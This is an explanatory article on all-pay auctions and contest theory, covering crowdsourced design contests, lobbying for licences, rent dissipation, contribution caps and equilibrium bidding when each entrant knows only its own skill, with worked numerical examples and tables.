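# All-pay auctions and their use as incentives for crowdsourced work

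## What an all-pay auction is

A company that wants a logo can post a short brief on a design website, offer a prize of a few hundred dollars and wait for entries. Designers submit finished drawings, the company picks one, and its designer takes the whole prize while the others get nothing for their work. *Creativity Under Fire* (Gross, 2018) studied contests of this kind that drew about 35 designers and 100 designs on average. *99designs* (Araujo, 2013) collected 38,361 logo contests run on one such site between 2010 and early 2012, and found that 84% of the 63,049 designers who entered them never won.

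Economists model a contest like this as an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its own bid and the highest bidder wins the prize. A bid is anything a participant commits and cannot recover, whether it is the money a lobbyist spends on dinners or a designer's evening of work. The same model applies to patent races, political campaigns and employees competing for a promotion.

### The payoff, and why effort counts as a bid

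Each bidder chooses a bid x, zero or more, without seeing what the others have chosen. Write v for the bidder's value, meaning what winning is worth to that bidder. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996), in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, give the payoff in three cases:

- v − x, if x is higher than every other bid
- −x, if some other bid is higher
- v/m − x on average, if m bidders tie for the highest bid, because a random draw then picks the winner

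Suppose three bidders each value a prize at 100 and bid 60, 40 and 10. All three pay their bids, but only the highest bidder wins the prize, so their payoffs are 40, −40 and −10. The runner-up does worst because they pay more than the third bidder and neither wins anything.

With money bids this is straightforward. A designer's effort, though, comes in hours or in quality, and designers differ in how easily they produce it. Baye and colleagues deal with this by a change of units. Let U be what the prize is worth to a designer in dollars, and let c be the designer's cost, also in dollars, of producing one unit of quality. A designer who enters work of quality x and wins gets

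U − cx, which after division by c becomes U/c − x = v − x, with v = U/c.

Dividing a loser's payoff of −cx by c likewise gives −x. Dividing all of a person's payoffs by the same positive number doesn't change which choice that person prefers, so the designer behaves exactly like a bidder with value U/c.

Suppose two designers compete for a $300 prize, and each point of quality takes $10 worth of the faster designer's time and $20 worth of the slower one's. Even if certain to win, the faster designer could supply at most 30 points without a loss, and the slower one at most 15. These limits are their values in the auction, so higher skill acts like a higher value. This simple conversion requires a constant cost per point, so that the tenth point of quality costs the same as the first.

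The theory's predictions also depend on what bidders know about each other. When everyone knows what the prize is worth to everyone else (known values), the theory predicts random bids. When each entrant knows only their own skill and the general spread of skill among rivals (private skills), it predicts a specific bid for each level of skill.

### Equilibrium, mixed strategies and rent dissipation

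Economists predict how people will bid by looking for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no bidder can gain by changing only their own. A prediction of this kind still holds when the bidders can foresee it. Corchón's survey *The theory of contests* traces the idea to John Nash in 1950 and an earlier version to Cournot in 1838. An equilibrium need not be good for the bidders, who might all prefer to spend less.

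In an all-pay auction with known values, no set of fixed bids is stable, because some bidder could always do better by changing theirs. Suppose two bidders value a prize at 100, and one plans to bid 40 and the other 60. The first would lose and still pay 40, so would do better to bid 61 or nothing. If the first bids nothing, the second would rather bid 1. But then the first could win with 2, and the bids would start rising again. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, note that this had led some to conjecture that the game has no equilibrium.

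The auction has an equilibrium once bidders can randomise. A mixed strategy is a rule for choosing a bid at random from a stated distribution, for instance "any amount between 0 and 100, all equally likely". A rival cannot plan to outbid someone using this strategy by a dollar, because the rival does not know what the bid will be. Every bid that the bidder might draw must bring the same expected payoff, because otherwise the bidder would stop using the worse ones.

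If bidders randomize, those in identical positions will make visibly different bids, and nobody will be able to say in advance who will bid high. This prediction is more modest than the idea that people bid by rolling dice, which can seem contrived because few do. Hillman and Samet cite a report that the results of early experiments with such contests were "all over the board". That is consistent with the prediction, but confused bidders would produce scattered results too.

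Much of this theory grew out of work on lobbying, and some of its vocabulary comes from there. A rent, in this sense, is the extra income that a privilege such as a monopoly licence or an import quota brings its holder. Rent seeking is spending to obtain it. Rent dissipation is the share of the prize's value that the competitors use up in the process:

rent dissipation = expected total of all bids ÷ value of the prize.

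If two firms spend 30 each on average to win a licence worth 100, the dissipation rate is 60%. Total spending above the value of the prize is called overdissipation. In equilibrium the expected rate cannot exceed 100%, because a bidder who expected to lose money on average would bid zero instead. But Baye, Kovenock and De Vries point out in *The incidence of overdissipation in rent-seeking contests* that spending in a single contest can exceed the prize's value, because bidders who randomise sometimes all bid high at once. For example, the bids of 60, 40 and 10 above add up to 110 for a prize worth 100.

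Whether dissipation is a loss to society depends on what the bids consist of. Money spent on lawyers to secure a monopoly produces nothing that anyone else wants. Corchón remarks that a planner who cared about welfare would stop such contests, but might subsidise a research contest with the same mathematics because the effort there produces something useful.

### Neighbouring formats

Several other games share parts of the all-pay rule, and papers switch freely between them. The table applies six payment rules to the same three bids, 60, 40 and 10.

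| Format | Who wins | Winner pays | Losers pay | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price auction, winner pays | Highest bidder | Own bid | Nothing | 60 |
| Second-price auction, winner pays | Highest bidder | Second-highest bid | Nothing | 40 |
| All-pay auction | Highest bidder | Own bid | Own bids | 110 |
| War of attrition | Highest bidder | Second-highest bid | Own bids | 90 |
| Dollar auction, top two pay | Highest bidder | Own bid | Runner-up pays own bid, others nothing | 100 |
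| Tullock contest | Random draw, weighted by bids | Own bid | Own bids | 110 |

The last column is arithmetic, not a forecast of what each format would raise. People bid more cautiously when they have to pay even if they lose. This caution exactly offsets the extra payments under certain conditions, mainly that bidders are indifferent to risk and their values are independent of one another. When the values are related, so that one bidder's high estimate makes high estimates by others more likely, the formats can raise different amounts on average. Krishna and Morgan (1997), in *An Analysis of the War of Attrition and the All-Pay Auction*, proved that if the relation is not too strong, the all-pay auction raises at least as much on average as the first-price auction, and the war of attrition at least as much as the all-pay auction.

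The war of attrition began as a model of two animals contesting a territory. Economists also use it for two firms that are losing money in a market while each waits for the other to leave. A contestant's bid is the length of time it is prepared to hold out. The winner can stop once the last rival gives up, so it pays only the second-highest bid. Krishna and Morgan therefore suggest that "second-price all-pay auction" would be a better name. In the equilibrium they derive for the war of attrition, bids grow without limit as a bidder's estimate of the prize approaches the highest possible estimate, even if the prize's value is finite. In the all-pay auction, where the winner pays its own bid, bids stay bounded.

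Shubik (1971), in *The Dollar Auction game*, made a party game out of the all-pay rule. An auctioneer offers a dollar bill to the highest bidder, open bids rise in steps of five cents, and the runner-up must also pay their bid. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) explains why the bidding escalates. A bidder who has offered 95 cents and then hears a bid of $1 can stop and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and, if that wins, lose only five cents. The rival then faces the same choice, and the price climbs past a dollar. Shubik recommended playing the game with a large crowd in high spirits.

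Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, note that some classroom versions charge only the top two bidders and others charge everyone. They analysed the version in which everyone pays, because all the parties to an arms race or a research race bear their costs. Shubik had conjectured that rational play would lead to revenue above the value of the prize, but they showed that no equilibrium does so in expectation. The game has a great many equilibria, which vary widely. In one, somebody bids five cents and nobody answers. In another, two bidders keep outbidding each other. With a one-dollar prize and five-cent steps, the one who is behind raises with probability 90% at every turn, and their combined payments average a dollar. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that the escalation people observe may be a failure to coordinate on one of the cheaper outcomes. That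 can explain long bidding wars, but not an auctioneer taking in more than a dollar on average, which requires some other explanation, such as bidders being unwilling to write off what they have spent.

Some crowdsourcing contests resemble a dollar auction more than a sealed-bid auction. Ødegaard and Zheng give the example of the Netflix Prize of 2006, which offered a million dollars for a film-recommendation algorithm at least 10% better than the company's own. Entrants could see one another's scores, so an entrant who had fallen behind could decide whether to add to the work they had already sunk into the contest.

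In all the formats so far the highest bid wins for certain. A Tullock contest, which takes its name from the economist Gordon Tullock, drops that. A higher bid raises the chance of winning without making it certain. With n contestants, contestant 1 wins with probability

p₁ = x₁ʳ / (x₁ʳ + x₂ʳ + … + xₙʳ),

and if nobody bids anything each has a chance of 1/n. The exponent r governs how much the bids matter. At r = 0 they have no effect at all. At r = 1 the contest is a raffle in which each dollar buys one ticket. With two contestants who bid 60 and 40, the higher bidder wins 60% of the time at r = 1, 69% at r = 2, 88% at r = 5 and 98% at r = 10. The reason is visible if one divides the formula through by the higher bid: the chance becomes 1/(1 + (40/60)ʳ), and a fraction below one shrinks towards zero as its power grows. In the limit the higher bidder always wins, and the Tullock contest has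 become an all-pay auction.

The exponent r affects the equilibrium bids as well as the odds of winning. *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) shows that two equal contestants have an equilibrium in fixed bids when r is no higher than 2. Each bids r/4 of the prize, so their combined bids equal half the prize in a raffle (r = 1) and all of it when r = 2. At r = 3 the formula gives 150%, which writers on rent seeking for some time mistakenly took as evidence that rational competitors would overspend. A contestant who expected to lose money at that bid would bid zero instead. In the true equilibrium at r = 3, contestants randomise their bids, and the expected total never exceeds the prize. When Millner and Pratt ran the r = 3 contest in a laboratory, their subjects' combined bids averaged 84% of the prize.

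Chance enters differently in the rank-order tournament, which Lazear and Rosen (1981) modeled in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* to explain why a vice-president's salary might triple on the day of promotion to president. In their model, a worker's output is effort plus luck. The employer sees only output and pays a fixed larger prize to the worker who produces more and a fixed smaller one to the other, whatever the margin. The large salary then serves to motivate the people below the president. An equilibrium in fixed efforts exists only if luck plays a big enough part. As luck shrinks, the contest approaches the all-pay auction and the fixed-effort equilibrium disappears.

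Real design contests have some of this noise. In Gross's data, where clients rated drawings from one to five stars, the top-rated design did not always win. But a five-star entry raised a designer's chance of winning as much as ten four-star entries, or nearly 2,000 one-star entries. The all-pay auction leaves out this noise, which seems tolerable on these figures when entries differ widely in quality, but less so when several are good.

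### What the organiser is after

Whether a contest has gone well depends on what the organiser wants from it. Suppose two contests offer the same prize. One draws three entries of quality 50 each, and the other draws entries of quality 90, 10 and 5. An organiser who wants the most total effort, the sum of all bids, would prefer the first contest (150 against 105), while one who can use only the best entry would prefer the second (90 against 50).

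Some organisers care about the total, such as an official who pockets what every lobbyist spends, or a company that keeps the rights to all submissions and can learn from each of them. A client who needs one logo cares only about the best entry. Araujo therefore counted a contest as a success if at least one design earned four stars or more, and did not average the ratings, because poor entries do the client no harm. The share of successful contests rose from 70% in the lowest price range to 83% in the highest. Most of the gain seems to have come from better-paid contests attracting more designers. Each designer submitted about four designs whatever the prize, and among contests with equally many designers the size of the prize made little difference. Counting submissions is a crude way to measure effort, and Araujo did not assign the prizes at random, so clients who paid more may have differed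 in other ways. Still, the finding suggests that a larger prize can help an organiser who wants one good entry by attracting more designers, even if none of them works harder.

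## Lobbying for a licence whose value everyone knows

Suppose a government has one licence to award and two firms want it. The licence would earn firm A $100 million and firm B $60 million, and both firms know both figures. An official will give it to whichever firm spends more on lobbying, and neither firm gets its money back. Che and Gale (1998) analyse this game in *Caps on Political Lobbying* and mention government contracts and military bases as other possible prizes.

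Losers get no refund because, as Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) point out in *Rigging the lobbying process*, a politician who returned their contributions would make it obvious that the favour had been for sale. Che and Gale add that even an honest official might award the licence based on spending. If the official wants it to go to the firm that can do most with it but cannot observe the firms' values, spending is a rough guide, because the firm with more to gain spends more on average.

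### Why neither firm can settle on one bid

Unequal fixed bids are unstable, as the earlier example of bids of 40 and 60 showed. Hillman and Samet rule out ties as well. If neither firm bids, either could take the licence for a dollar. If they tie at a positive amount below 60, either would gain by bidding slightly more. If they tie at 60 or more, B pays at least 60 for an even chance at a licence it values at 60, and would do better to bid nothing.

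So the firms must randomise. We can work out how from the payoff each can guarantee itself. B will never bid more than 60, because the licence is worth only 60 to B. A can therefore guarantee itself a payoff of about 40 by bidding slightly more than 60.

B has no such guarantee, and its expected payoff in equilibrium is zero. Both firms' lowest bids lie close to zero. If A never bid below 20, for instance, B would have no use for bids between 0 and 20, and A could then cut its lowest bids without losing any more often. A bid near zero can earn A its 40 only if B bids exactly zero at least 40% of the time. A bid of zero earns B nothing, and all the bids B uses must have the same expected payoff, so that payoff is zero. A cannot earn more than 40, because it would have to keep all its bids below 60 to do so, and B could then profit by bidding just above the highest of them.

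The rest is algebra. Write F_A(x) for the probability that A bids x or less, and F_B(x) for the same probability for B. If B bids x, it beats A with probability F_A(x), and its payoff must be zero whatever x it picks:

60 · F_A(x) − x = 0, so F_A(x) = x/60.

If A bids x, it beats B with probability F_B(x), and its payoff must always be 40:

100 · F_B(x) − x = 40, so F_B(x) = 0.4 + x/100.

Firm A therefore picks a bid between 0 and 60, with every amount equally likely, and spends 30 on average. Firm B bids zero with probability 0.4 and otherwise picks the same way as A, so it spends 18 on average. Expected total spending is 48. B wins 30% of the time, because it bids above zero 60% of the time and wins half of those times. A's expected payoff is 0.7 × 100 − 30 = 40 and B's is 0.3 × 60 − 18 = 0, which agrees with the starting point.

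For any two values, with v₁ the larger, Che and Gale give the expected total as

v₂(v₁ + v₂) / 2v₁.

In this solution, each firm's bids depend on the other firm's value. A stronger favourite discourages its rival, which lowers total spending. If the licence became worth 200 to A, for example, A would bid as before, but B would stay out 70% of the time instead of 40%, and total spending would fall from 48 to 39.

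The official would collect more from an open auction in which only the winner pays. A would outbid B at 60, so the official would collect 60 and the licence would always go to the firm that values it more. *Comparing Complete Information All-Pay Auctions* (Vartiainen, 2007) ranks the second-price all-pay auction, or war of attrition, above both formats. By its formula, the war of attrition would raise 75 here, in the equilibrium where either firm might bid any amount. Oddly, B's bids in that equilibrium average 100 and A's only 60, so A wins just 37.5% of the time.

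### More than two firms

A third firm, C, values the licence at 50. If C bids 30, it beats A half the time and B 70% of the time, so it beats both 35% of the time. That chance is worth 17.5 to C, less than the 30 it bids. Every other positive bid also loses money on average, because B only breaks even when it faces A alone, and C would have to beat both firms to win a licence it values less than B does.

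Hillman and Riley (1989), in *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, showed that when contenders all value the prize differently, only the two with the highest values bid, however many others would like it. They offered this as an explanation for why few groups actively compete for a political favour, and why those that do spend little compared with what it is worth.

Equal values change the picture. If n firms all value the licence at v, Hillman and Samet's symmetric equilibrium has each of them bid x or less with probability

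F(x) = (x/v)^(1/(n−1)).

A bid of x then beats all n − 1 rivals with probability x/v. Winning is worth v, so the bid brings in x on average, which is what it costs, and every firm's expected payoff is zero. The average bid is v/n, so the n firms together spend v on average, the full value of the prize, whether there are two of them or ten. The number of firms does change the individual bids. With a prize of 100, two firms bid 50 each on average. Ten firms bid 10 each on average, but half of their bids are below 0.2, and a few large ones make up most of the total.

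Hillman and Samet believed that the only other equilibria were those in which some of the firms stay out altogether. Baye and colleagues showed in their 1996 paper that with three or more equal firms there are infinitely many. In one of them, with three firms and a prize of 100, the third firm bids zero half the time and otherwise bids between 25 and 100. The other two bid below 25 as often as in the symmetric equilibrium, but their bids in that range tend to be higher, so the third firm would lose money by bidding there. The third firm spends about 29 on average and the others about 35 each. Expected total spending is still 100 and each firm's expected payoff is still zero, as in every equilibrium of the equal-value game. An observer who saw the third firm abstain half the time might mistake it for a weaker contender, although it values the licence as much as the others do.

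When one bidder is stronger than several equal rivals, the total bid depends on which equilibrium they play. Baye and colleagues illustrate this with a contest over a public utility. Several producers lobby for the right to run it as a monopoly, and a consumer organisation lobbies against them. A winning producer earns the monopoly profit, T. If the consumers win, the regulator sets the price at marginal cost (the cost of supplying one more unit), so they keep T and also avoid the deadweight loss, H, which is the value of the purchases that the monopoly price would have discouraged. Winning is therefore worth T + H to the consumers and T to each producer.

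When there are two producers, with T = 60 and H = 40, this is the same as the licence game with values of 100, 60 and 60. In one equilibrium, only one producer lobbies, and the numbers are the same as for firms A and B. In another, both producers follow the same strategy, and each stays out 63% of the time. The table shows both cases, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| | One producer lobbies | Both producers lobby alike |
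|---|---|---|
| Consumers' average spending | 30.0 | 26.0 |
| Producers' combined average spending | 18.0 | 20.4 |
| Expected total spending | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Chance that a producer wins | 30% | 34% |
| Expected deadweight loss | 12.0 | 13.6 |
| Total spending plus deadweight loss | 60.0 | 60.0 |

A second active producer lowers total spending, because the consumers cut theirs by more than the producers add. A regulator who keeps the money would therefore prefer one producer. If all the spending is wasted, society loses 60, the monopoly profit, whether there are one or two producers. If half is transferred rather than wasted, society loses 36.0 with one producer and 36.8 with two, so it would also prefer one. These differences are small, and the example depends on the consumers' ability to act as one bidder. Che and Gale note that members of a diffuse group such as consumers may each leave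 the others to pay, so the group bids as if the prize were worth much less to it.

### How much of the prize the contest uses up

Early writers on rent seeking wanted to know what monopolies and import quotas cost society. Hillman and Samet describe a presumption, which they associate with Gordon Tullock, Anne Krueger and Richard Posner, that competitors for a privilege worth 100 will spend 100 in total pursuing it. If dissipation is complete in this way, an economist can estimate the waste from the monopoly's profits alone, without records of lobbying, which are hard to find. Aidt and Hillman note that dissipation is complete when entry is free and competitors are indifferent to risk.

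Franklin Fisher objected in 1985 that many contests are open only to a few insiders. Hillman and Samet's result partly answers this objection, since two contenders are enough to dissipate the whole prize on average if they value the prize equally. Firms A and B value the licence differently, and together they spend 48 on average, which is 80% of what it is worth to B and less than half of what it is worth to A.

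The public utility example shows how the presumption can be wrong. If the two producers faced no opposition, they would spend a total of 60 and the monopoly would be certain, so lobbying and deadweight loss would together cost society 100. When consumers also lobby, the cost falls to 60. Their lobbying is wasteful too, but it reduces the producers' spending and often prevents the monopoly.

Dissipation is also incomplete if the contenders dislike risk, or if the official sets a minimum bid, or reserve. Suppose two firms value a licence at 100 and no bid below 20 counts. Each firm bids zero with probability 0.2, so 4% of the time neither bids and the licence goes unawarded. Total spending averages 96, which is also the expected value of the licences awarded. As the number of firms grows, the expected total falls towards 80, which is the prize minus the reserve.

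Tullock came to believe that rational competitors could spend more than the prize is worth even on average. He had misread his own contest formula at high values of r. Baye and colleagues reprint some of his remarks about the result. He said that he had "astonished" himself, and that a leading journal had rejected the paper because the result "could not possibly be true". When business students played the contest with r = 3 and did not overspend on average, he concluded that "these people do not understand the game". In the corrected solution, rational players do not overspend on average either.

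In a single play, however, the firms' combined bids often exceed the licence's value. When two equal firms each draw a bid evenly between 0 and 100, their total averages 100 and exceeds 100 half the time. Baye and colleagues calculate that this share falls towards 44% as the number of equal firms grows. Many contests could therefore be ruinously expensive without anyone having miscalculated. Overspending is rarer when the firms value the licence differently. The combined bids of A and B exceed 60 in 30% of plays and 100 in about 3%.

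Vartiainen finds overspending on average when costs are not proportional to bids. In one example, two equal bidders have costs that rise with the square of the bid. On average, their bids add up to a third more than the prize, but their costs add up to exactly the prize, because most of the bids cost less than their face value. This is overdissipation if one counts what the official receives, but not if one counts what the bidders give up.

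### Shutting out the strongest bidder

If three firms again value the licence at 100, 60 and 60, their total expected spending is at most 48. If the politician bars the strongest firm, the other two are evenly matched and spend 60 in total on average. A politician who wants contributions therefore gains at least 12 by excluding the firm that values the licence most. Baye and colleagues showed this in their 1993 paper on lobbying and suggested that politicians might exclude firms for this reason.

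Excluding the strongest firm raises the politician's revenue only if the remaining firms are well matched. Suppose the third firm's value is 50 instead of 60. With the strongest firm excluded, the formula for two bidders gives 50 × 110/120, or about 46, which is less than the 48 the politician would get by leaving everyone in. With these numbers, exclusion pays only if the third firm's value is above roughly 52. Society also loses something from exclusion, because the licence can no longer go to the firm that values it most.

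Gale and Stegeman (1994), in *Exclusion in All-Pay Auctions*, objected that the politician has a better option, which is to handicap the favourite instead of barring it. Let A and one rival compete, but announce that A must outbid the rival by 40 to win. A responds by adding 40 to every bid it would have made, and the rival bids as before. Each firm's chance of winning stays the same, and the politician collects 88 instead of 48. (Strictly, the required lead must be slightly less than 40, so that A still has something to gain.)

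They show that under this rule, barring the strongest firm never increases the contributions the politician collects, but replacing the second-strongest with a very weak one can. If A's only rival valued the licence at 10, the politician could demand a lead of almost 90 and collect about 95. The scheme works only if the firms believe that the politician will stick to the announced rule and sometimes turn down the higher contribution. A politician who can only promise the licence to the biggest spender has to rely on excluding firms instead.

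### A limit on bids that raises spending

Governments that worry about lobbying often limit how much any one donor can contribute. When Che and Gale wrote, American law let individuals give a candidate at most $1,000 per election and let political action committees give at most $5,000. Che and Gale showed that such a cap can increase total spending in an all-pay auction.

Suppose neither firm may spend more than 29 on lobbying for the licence. If both spend 29, they tie, and each has an even chance of winning. A's expected payoff is 50 − 29 = 21 and B's is 30 − 29 = 1. Neither firm may spend more, and a firm that spent less would lose, so neither wants to change. Total spending is 58, compared with 48 without the cap.

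Without a cap, A could always outbid B, which deterred B from bidding 40% of the time and kept B's average spending to 18. With the cap, B can spend 29 for an even chance of winning, which is just worth doing, so B now spends 29 every time. A's average spending falls slightly, from 30 to 29.

| Cap | Total spending | A's chance of winning | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 70% | 40 | 0 |
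| 40 | 48 | 70% | 40 | 0 |
| 29 | 58 | 50% | 21 | 1 |
| 24 | 48 | 50% | 26 | 6 |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 40 | 20 |

A cap between 30 and 60 changes the distribution of each firm's bids but not the average. At a cap of 40, A bids 40 two-thirds of the time and otherwise bids between 0 and 20, so its average bid is still 30. Caps between 24 and 30 raise total spending, and caps below 24 reduce it. Any cap below 30 makes the outcome less efficient, since A now wins only half the time. If both firms valued the licence at 60, they would already spend a total of 60 on average, and no cap could raise that.

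Che and Gale observed that spending on congressional races had doubled since Congress limited campaign contributions in the 1970s. They did not treat this as proof that the limits caused the increase, because much else had changed and contributors had ways around the limits, such as giving "soft money" to a party instead of a candidate.

Those ways around the limits also matter for the theory. In the model, nobody can bid 30 when the cap is 29. Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in a comment also titled *Caps on Political Lobbying*, let the firms exceed the cap at an extra cost, such as a fine or less efficient spending, and found that the cap then reduces spending. But Che and Gale (2006), replying under the same title, summarised the finding as showing that such a cap has no effect.

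Both descriptions can be right, depending on whether one measures the firms' costs or the money the politician receives. If both firms face the same extra cost, each can decide how much cost to bear and contribute the corresponding amount. The game is then the same as before when measured in costs, so the firms together still bear 48 on average and A still wins 70% of the time. But each dollar contributed above the cap now costs a firm more than a dollar, so the politician receives less.

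Two other papers narrow the result further. *The Effectiveness of Caps on Political Lobbying* considers a government that must set the cap before it knows the lobbyists' values. A lower cap can raise spending in a particular case, as 29 does here, but it always lowers expected spending, averaged over the values the lobbyists might have. *Politician preferences and caps on political lobbying* (2006) assumes that the politician prefers one side's policy, and finds that once a cap is low enough to restrict the bids, lowering it further always reduces expected contributions. Che and Gale's example therefore shows that a cap can raise spending, but it gives little reason to expect that a typical cap will.

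### Bidders who may fail to take part

Equal bidders earn nothing on average in any of the equilibria without a cap, so it is hard to see why they would enter. Lewenberg, Lev and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Failures in All-Pay Auctions*, suggest one reason: rivals do not always turn up. In their model, every bidder values the prize equally and has some probability of taking part. Bidders know these probabilities when they bid, but not who will take part.

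Suppose two firms value a licence at 100 and each takes part 80% of the time. A firm that turns up and bids almost nothing still wins if its rival is absent, which happens 20% of the time. Its payoff from that bid is therefore 20, and in equilibrium every other bid it uses must earn the same. The indifference condition becomes

100 · (0.2 + 0.8 · F(x)) − x = 20, so F(x) = x/80.

Each firm that takes part chooses its bid at random, with every amount between 0 and 80 equally likely, so its average bid is 40. Since each firm takes part with probability 0.8, expected total spending is 2 × 0.8 × 40 = 64. If both firms were certain to take part, expected total spending would be 100 and their expected profits would be zero.

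Firms that differ in how likely they are to take part bid differently, even though the prize is worth the same to all of them. Lewenberg and colleagues give an example with four bidders who take part with probabilities of one third, one half, three quarters and one. For a prize of 100, their average bids when they take part are about 52, 39, 28 and 21 respectively. The bidder that always takes part bids least because it will often meet little competition. On average, each bidder earns about 8 when it takes part, and the four together spend about 78. If two of the four were certain to take part, everyone's profit would drop to zero again.

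An organiser who wants the largest total of bids would like as many reliable bidders as possible, but one who can use only the best bid would rather have two bidders who are certain to take part and others who rarely do. When all bidders are certain to take part, the highest bid averages 67 with two bidders and only 57 with four, because each bids less as the chance of winning shrinks.

A firm can even profit from being known to stay out sometimes. If one firm always takes part, its only rival earns the most when others know that the rival takes part half the time. The rival then earns 50 each time it takes part, or 25 on average overall. It would earn nothing if it were known to take part every time.

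The model assumes that bidders are absent for reasons outside their control, such as illness or a failed connection. This assumption fits less well where people choose whether to enter, because the profits should attract newcomers, whose competition would soon shrink those profits. In the example with 80% reliability, a third firm would cut the profit from taking part from 20 to 4, and a fourth would cut it to less than 1.

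## A contest in which each entrant knows only its own skill

The two lobbying firms each knew what the licence was worth to the other, but designers who enter a logo contest rarely know how good their rivals are. They know how quickly they themselves work, and they may have a fair idea of how good people on the site tend to be. Economists model this by assuming that each entrant's skill is an independent draw from a distribution that everyone knows, and that only the entrant sees their own draw.

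In *Optimal Crowdsourcing Contests*, Chawla, Hartline and Sivan (2011) set the reward to 1 and measure costs as a fraction of it. An entry of quality x costs x/v for an entrant with skill v, so by the earlier change of units, v is also the entrant's value in an all-pay auction.

In equilibrium, each level of skill has its own bid, so nobody needs to randomise. More skilled entrants bid more. Solving the contest means finding the function β(v) that gives the bid for each skill v.

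### Deriving the bid from the first-order condition

Let n be the number of entrants, F(v) the probability that any one rival has skill v or less, and f(v) the density of skill at v. Suppose that all the rivals follow the same increasing function β. An entrant who bids β(z) is in effect imitating someone of skill z, and wins if all n − 1 rivals have less skill than that. The expected payoff of an entrant with skill v is then

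v · F(z)ⁿ⁻¹ − β(z).

Raising z slightly increases the chance of winning at the rate (n − 1)F(z)ⁿ⁻²f(z), and winning is worth v. It also increases the bid at the rate β′(z), and the entrant pays the bid for certain. At the best choice of z the gain and the cost are equal:

v(n − 1)F(z)ⁿ⁻²f(z) = β′(z).

Amann and Leininger (1996), in *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Incomplete Information*, give the intuition for two bidders. A bidder who raises a bid slightly always pays the full increase, but the increase changes the result only if the rival's bid lies between the old bid and the new one.

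In equilibrium, entrants must do best by bidding according to their own skill, so z must equal v. Someone with no skill bids zero, and adding up the increases from there gives the bidding function:

β(v) = ∫₀ᵛ t(n − 1)F(t)ⁿ⁻²f(t) dt.

The stationary point at z = v is a maximum. With this β, the payoff changes with z at the rate (v − z)(n − 1)F(z)ⁿ⁻²f(z), which is positive when z is below v and negative when z is above it. An entrant therefore lowers its payoff by bidding as if it were weaker or stronger than it is.

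The simplest case has skills spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that F(t) = t and f(t) = 1. The integral becomes

β(v) = ((n − 1)/n) · vⁿ.

With five entrants, someone with skill 0.9 bids about 0.47 and someone with skill 0.5 bids 0.025. The first is less than twice as skilled as the second but submits work nearly 19 times as good.

### The same bid from revenue equivalence

The revenue equivalence theorem gives the same answer with less calculus. In *Optimal Auction Design*, Myerson (1981) proved that a seller's expected revenue depends only on who gets the prize in each possible situation and on what each bidder would expect to earn if they placed the lowest possible value on the prize. Two auctions that match on both raise the same amount on average, even if they charge bidders differently.

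Riley and Samuelson (1981), in *Optimal Auctions*, give a short proof that when bidders' values come from the same distribution, a bidder with a given value pays the same amount on average under any payment rule that awards the prize to the highest value. Let P(z) be the payment a bidder expects to make by bidding like someone with value z. Under any such rule, a bidder with value v chooses z to maximise v · F(z)ⁿ⁻¹ − P(z). This is the problem above with P in place of β, so it has the same solution for every such rule, although the rule can shift payments between winning and losing.

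We can therefore find the all-pay bid by working out the expected payment in a second-price auction, which is easier to analyze. Only the winner pays in that auction, and bidders do best to bid their true values. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a bidder with value v wins with probability vⁿ⁻¹ and then pays the highest rival value, which averages (n − 1)v/n, so the expected payment is ((n − 1)/n) · vⁿ. Bidders in an all-pay auction always pay what they bid, so this must also be the all-pay bid.

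The same reasoning explains why all-pay bids are lower than bids in a first-price auction, where only the winner pays. The first-price bid is (n − 1)v/n, and the all-pay bid is that amount multiplied by the chance of winning, so the bidders least likely to win reduce their bids by the largest proportion. With five bidders, someone with value 0.9 would bid 0.72 in a first-price auction. They win 66% of the time, so their all-pay bid is 0.47. Someone with value 0.5 would bid 0.40 but wins only 6% of the time, so their all-pay bid is 0.025.

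Chawla and colleagues compare the winner-pays formats to ordinary procurement, in which contractors promise a quality and only the chosen one does the work. If a client hired a designer that way, these two people would promise qualities of 0.72 and 0.40, whereas in a contest they would deliver 0.47 and 0.025.

### What each entrant spends and earns

The table shows what the formula implies for a contest with five entrants and a reward of $1,000.

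| Skill | Quality of entry | Cost of effort | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.002 | $6 | 0.8% | $2 |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | $50 | 6% | $12 |
| 0.7 | 0.134 | $192 | 24% | $48 |
| 0.9 | 0.472 | $525 | 66% | $131 |
| 1.0 | 0.800 | $800 | 100% | $200 |

Each entrant spends four fifths of their expected winnings and keeps one fifth. With n entrants, the share they keep is 1/n. These shares are averages over many contests; in a single contest, the entrant with skill 0.9 either gains $475 or loses $525.

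Entrants make a profit because rivals can't see how skilled they are. Someone with skill 0.9 could always submit the entry that a person with skill 0.89 would submit and win just as often with less effort. Expected profit must therefore rise with skill, from zero for the least skilled entrant. When values are known, rivals can compete this advantage away, so equal bidders expect no profit.

An entrant with skill v spends ((n − 1)/n) · vⁿ⁻¹ times the reward. Because skills are evenly spread, vⁿ⁻¹ averages 1/n, so n entrants together spend an expected (n − 1)/n of the reward. With five entrants and a $1,000 reward, that is $800, a dissipation rate of 80%.

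The average of vⁿ is 1/(n + 1), so the expected total quality is (n − 1)/(n + 1), or two thirds with five entrants. This equals the average second-highest skill among the five, which is what a second-price auction would raise on average.

### What changes as more people enter

| Entrants | Bid at skill 0.5 | Bid at skill 0.9 | Bid at skill 1 | Expected total quality | Share of reward spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
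| 2 | 0.125 | 0.405 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.486 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.472 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.314 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 90% |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 0.115 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 95% |

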